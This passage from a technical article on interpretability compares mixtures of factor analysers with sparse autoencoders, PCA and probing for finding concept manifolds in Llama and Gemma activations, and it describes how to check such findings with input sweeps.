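| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAEs in every row. For continents, it also beats distributed alignment search, which trains its subspace on the task. But the comparison with SAEs isn't entirely fair, because Shafran and colleagues trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training data.

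It is also doubtful how much of the advantage comes from dividing the space into patches. On the three geographical tasks, a single factor analyser with no patches did as well as MFA. The patches helped only with answer position, where the single analyser scored about 35 in both models. Even there, ordinary PCA did better than MFA on Llama.

Steering was evaluated with a score that combined fluency with how well the text expressed the intended concept. On Gemma, moving an activation towards a patch's centre achieved roughly twice the median score of SAE features. On Llama, the median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

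Superposition is the deeper problem for patches. An activation on "Tuesday" also reflects the topic and style of the text, but an MFA usually assigns it to a single patch. If topic matters as much as the day, seven days in twenty topics could need 140 patches, unless the ten directions within each patch capture the variation in either day or topic. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for methods that describe activations by reference points. When the contributions of two concepts add together, reference points that fit the sums can't also lie on either concept's own manifold. The MFA they trained at layer 19 of Llama explained only about 55% of the variance, compared with more than 85% for the SAEs they analysed.

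### Checking a discovery with a sweep

The methods trade prior knowledge for different blind spots:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input sweep and PCA | The concept, its values and their order | Unexpected concepts, and shapes with little variance |
| SMDS | Labels and a list of shapes | Any shape not on the list |
| Manifold Probe | Labels and many examples | Jumps between values, and anything a linear readout can't predict |
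| Grouping SAE features | A trained SAE | Diluted manifolds, and concepts the SAE didn't learn |
| MFA | The number of patches and their dimensions | Order between patches, rings within a patch, and rare concepts |

PCA is a good check on the two methods that use labels. After SMDS has found a circle of dates, a researcher can average the activations for each date and see whether the circle appears in the top components. For Modell's curve, the researcher could average the activations for the works from each year, ideally with equal numbers of songs, films and books. If the shape doesn't appear, it may still exist in directions with little variance. Running PCA within the subspace that the method found can help reveal it, but the labels helped to choose that subspace, so the test should include a comparison with shuffled labels.

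The methods without labels produce a group of features or patches, and the researcher has to guess what concept the group represents. That guess gives them a concept to vary in a sweep. With an MFA, they can first run PCA directly on the centres of neighbouring patches. With either method, they need new prompts to test the guess, because they chose the group from hundreds or thousands for how interesting it looked on the original text, so that text can't also confirm it.

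For the measurement-error group, the prompts could report the same measurement with a stated error of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and so on up to 50%. Some prompts should use words such as "roughly" instead, to separate imprecision from the digits used to express it. The researcher would average the activations for each level of error, project them onto the span of the SAE group and run PCA there. A steady progression from precise to imprecise would support a manifold, while two tight clumps would suggest that the model only distinguishes careful measurements from rough ones. If the progression appeared, patching could test whether moving the activation for a precise measurement along it makes the model describe the result with less confidence.
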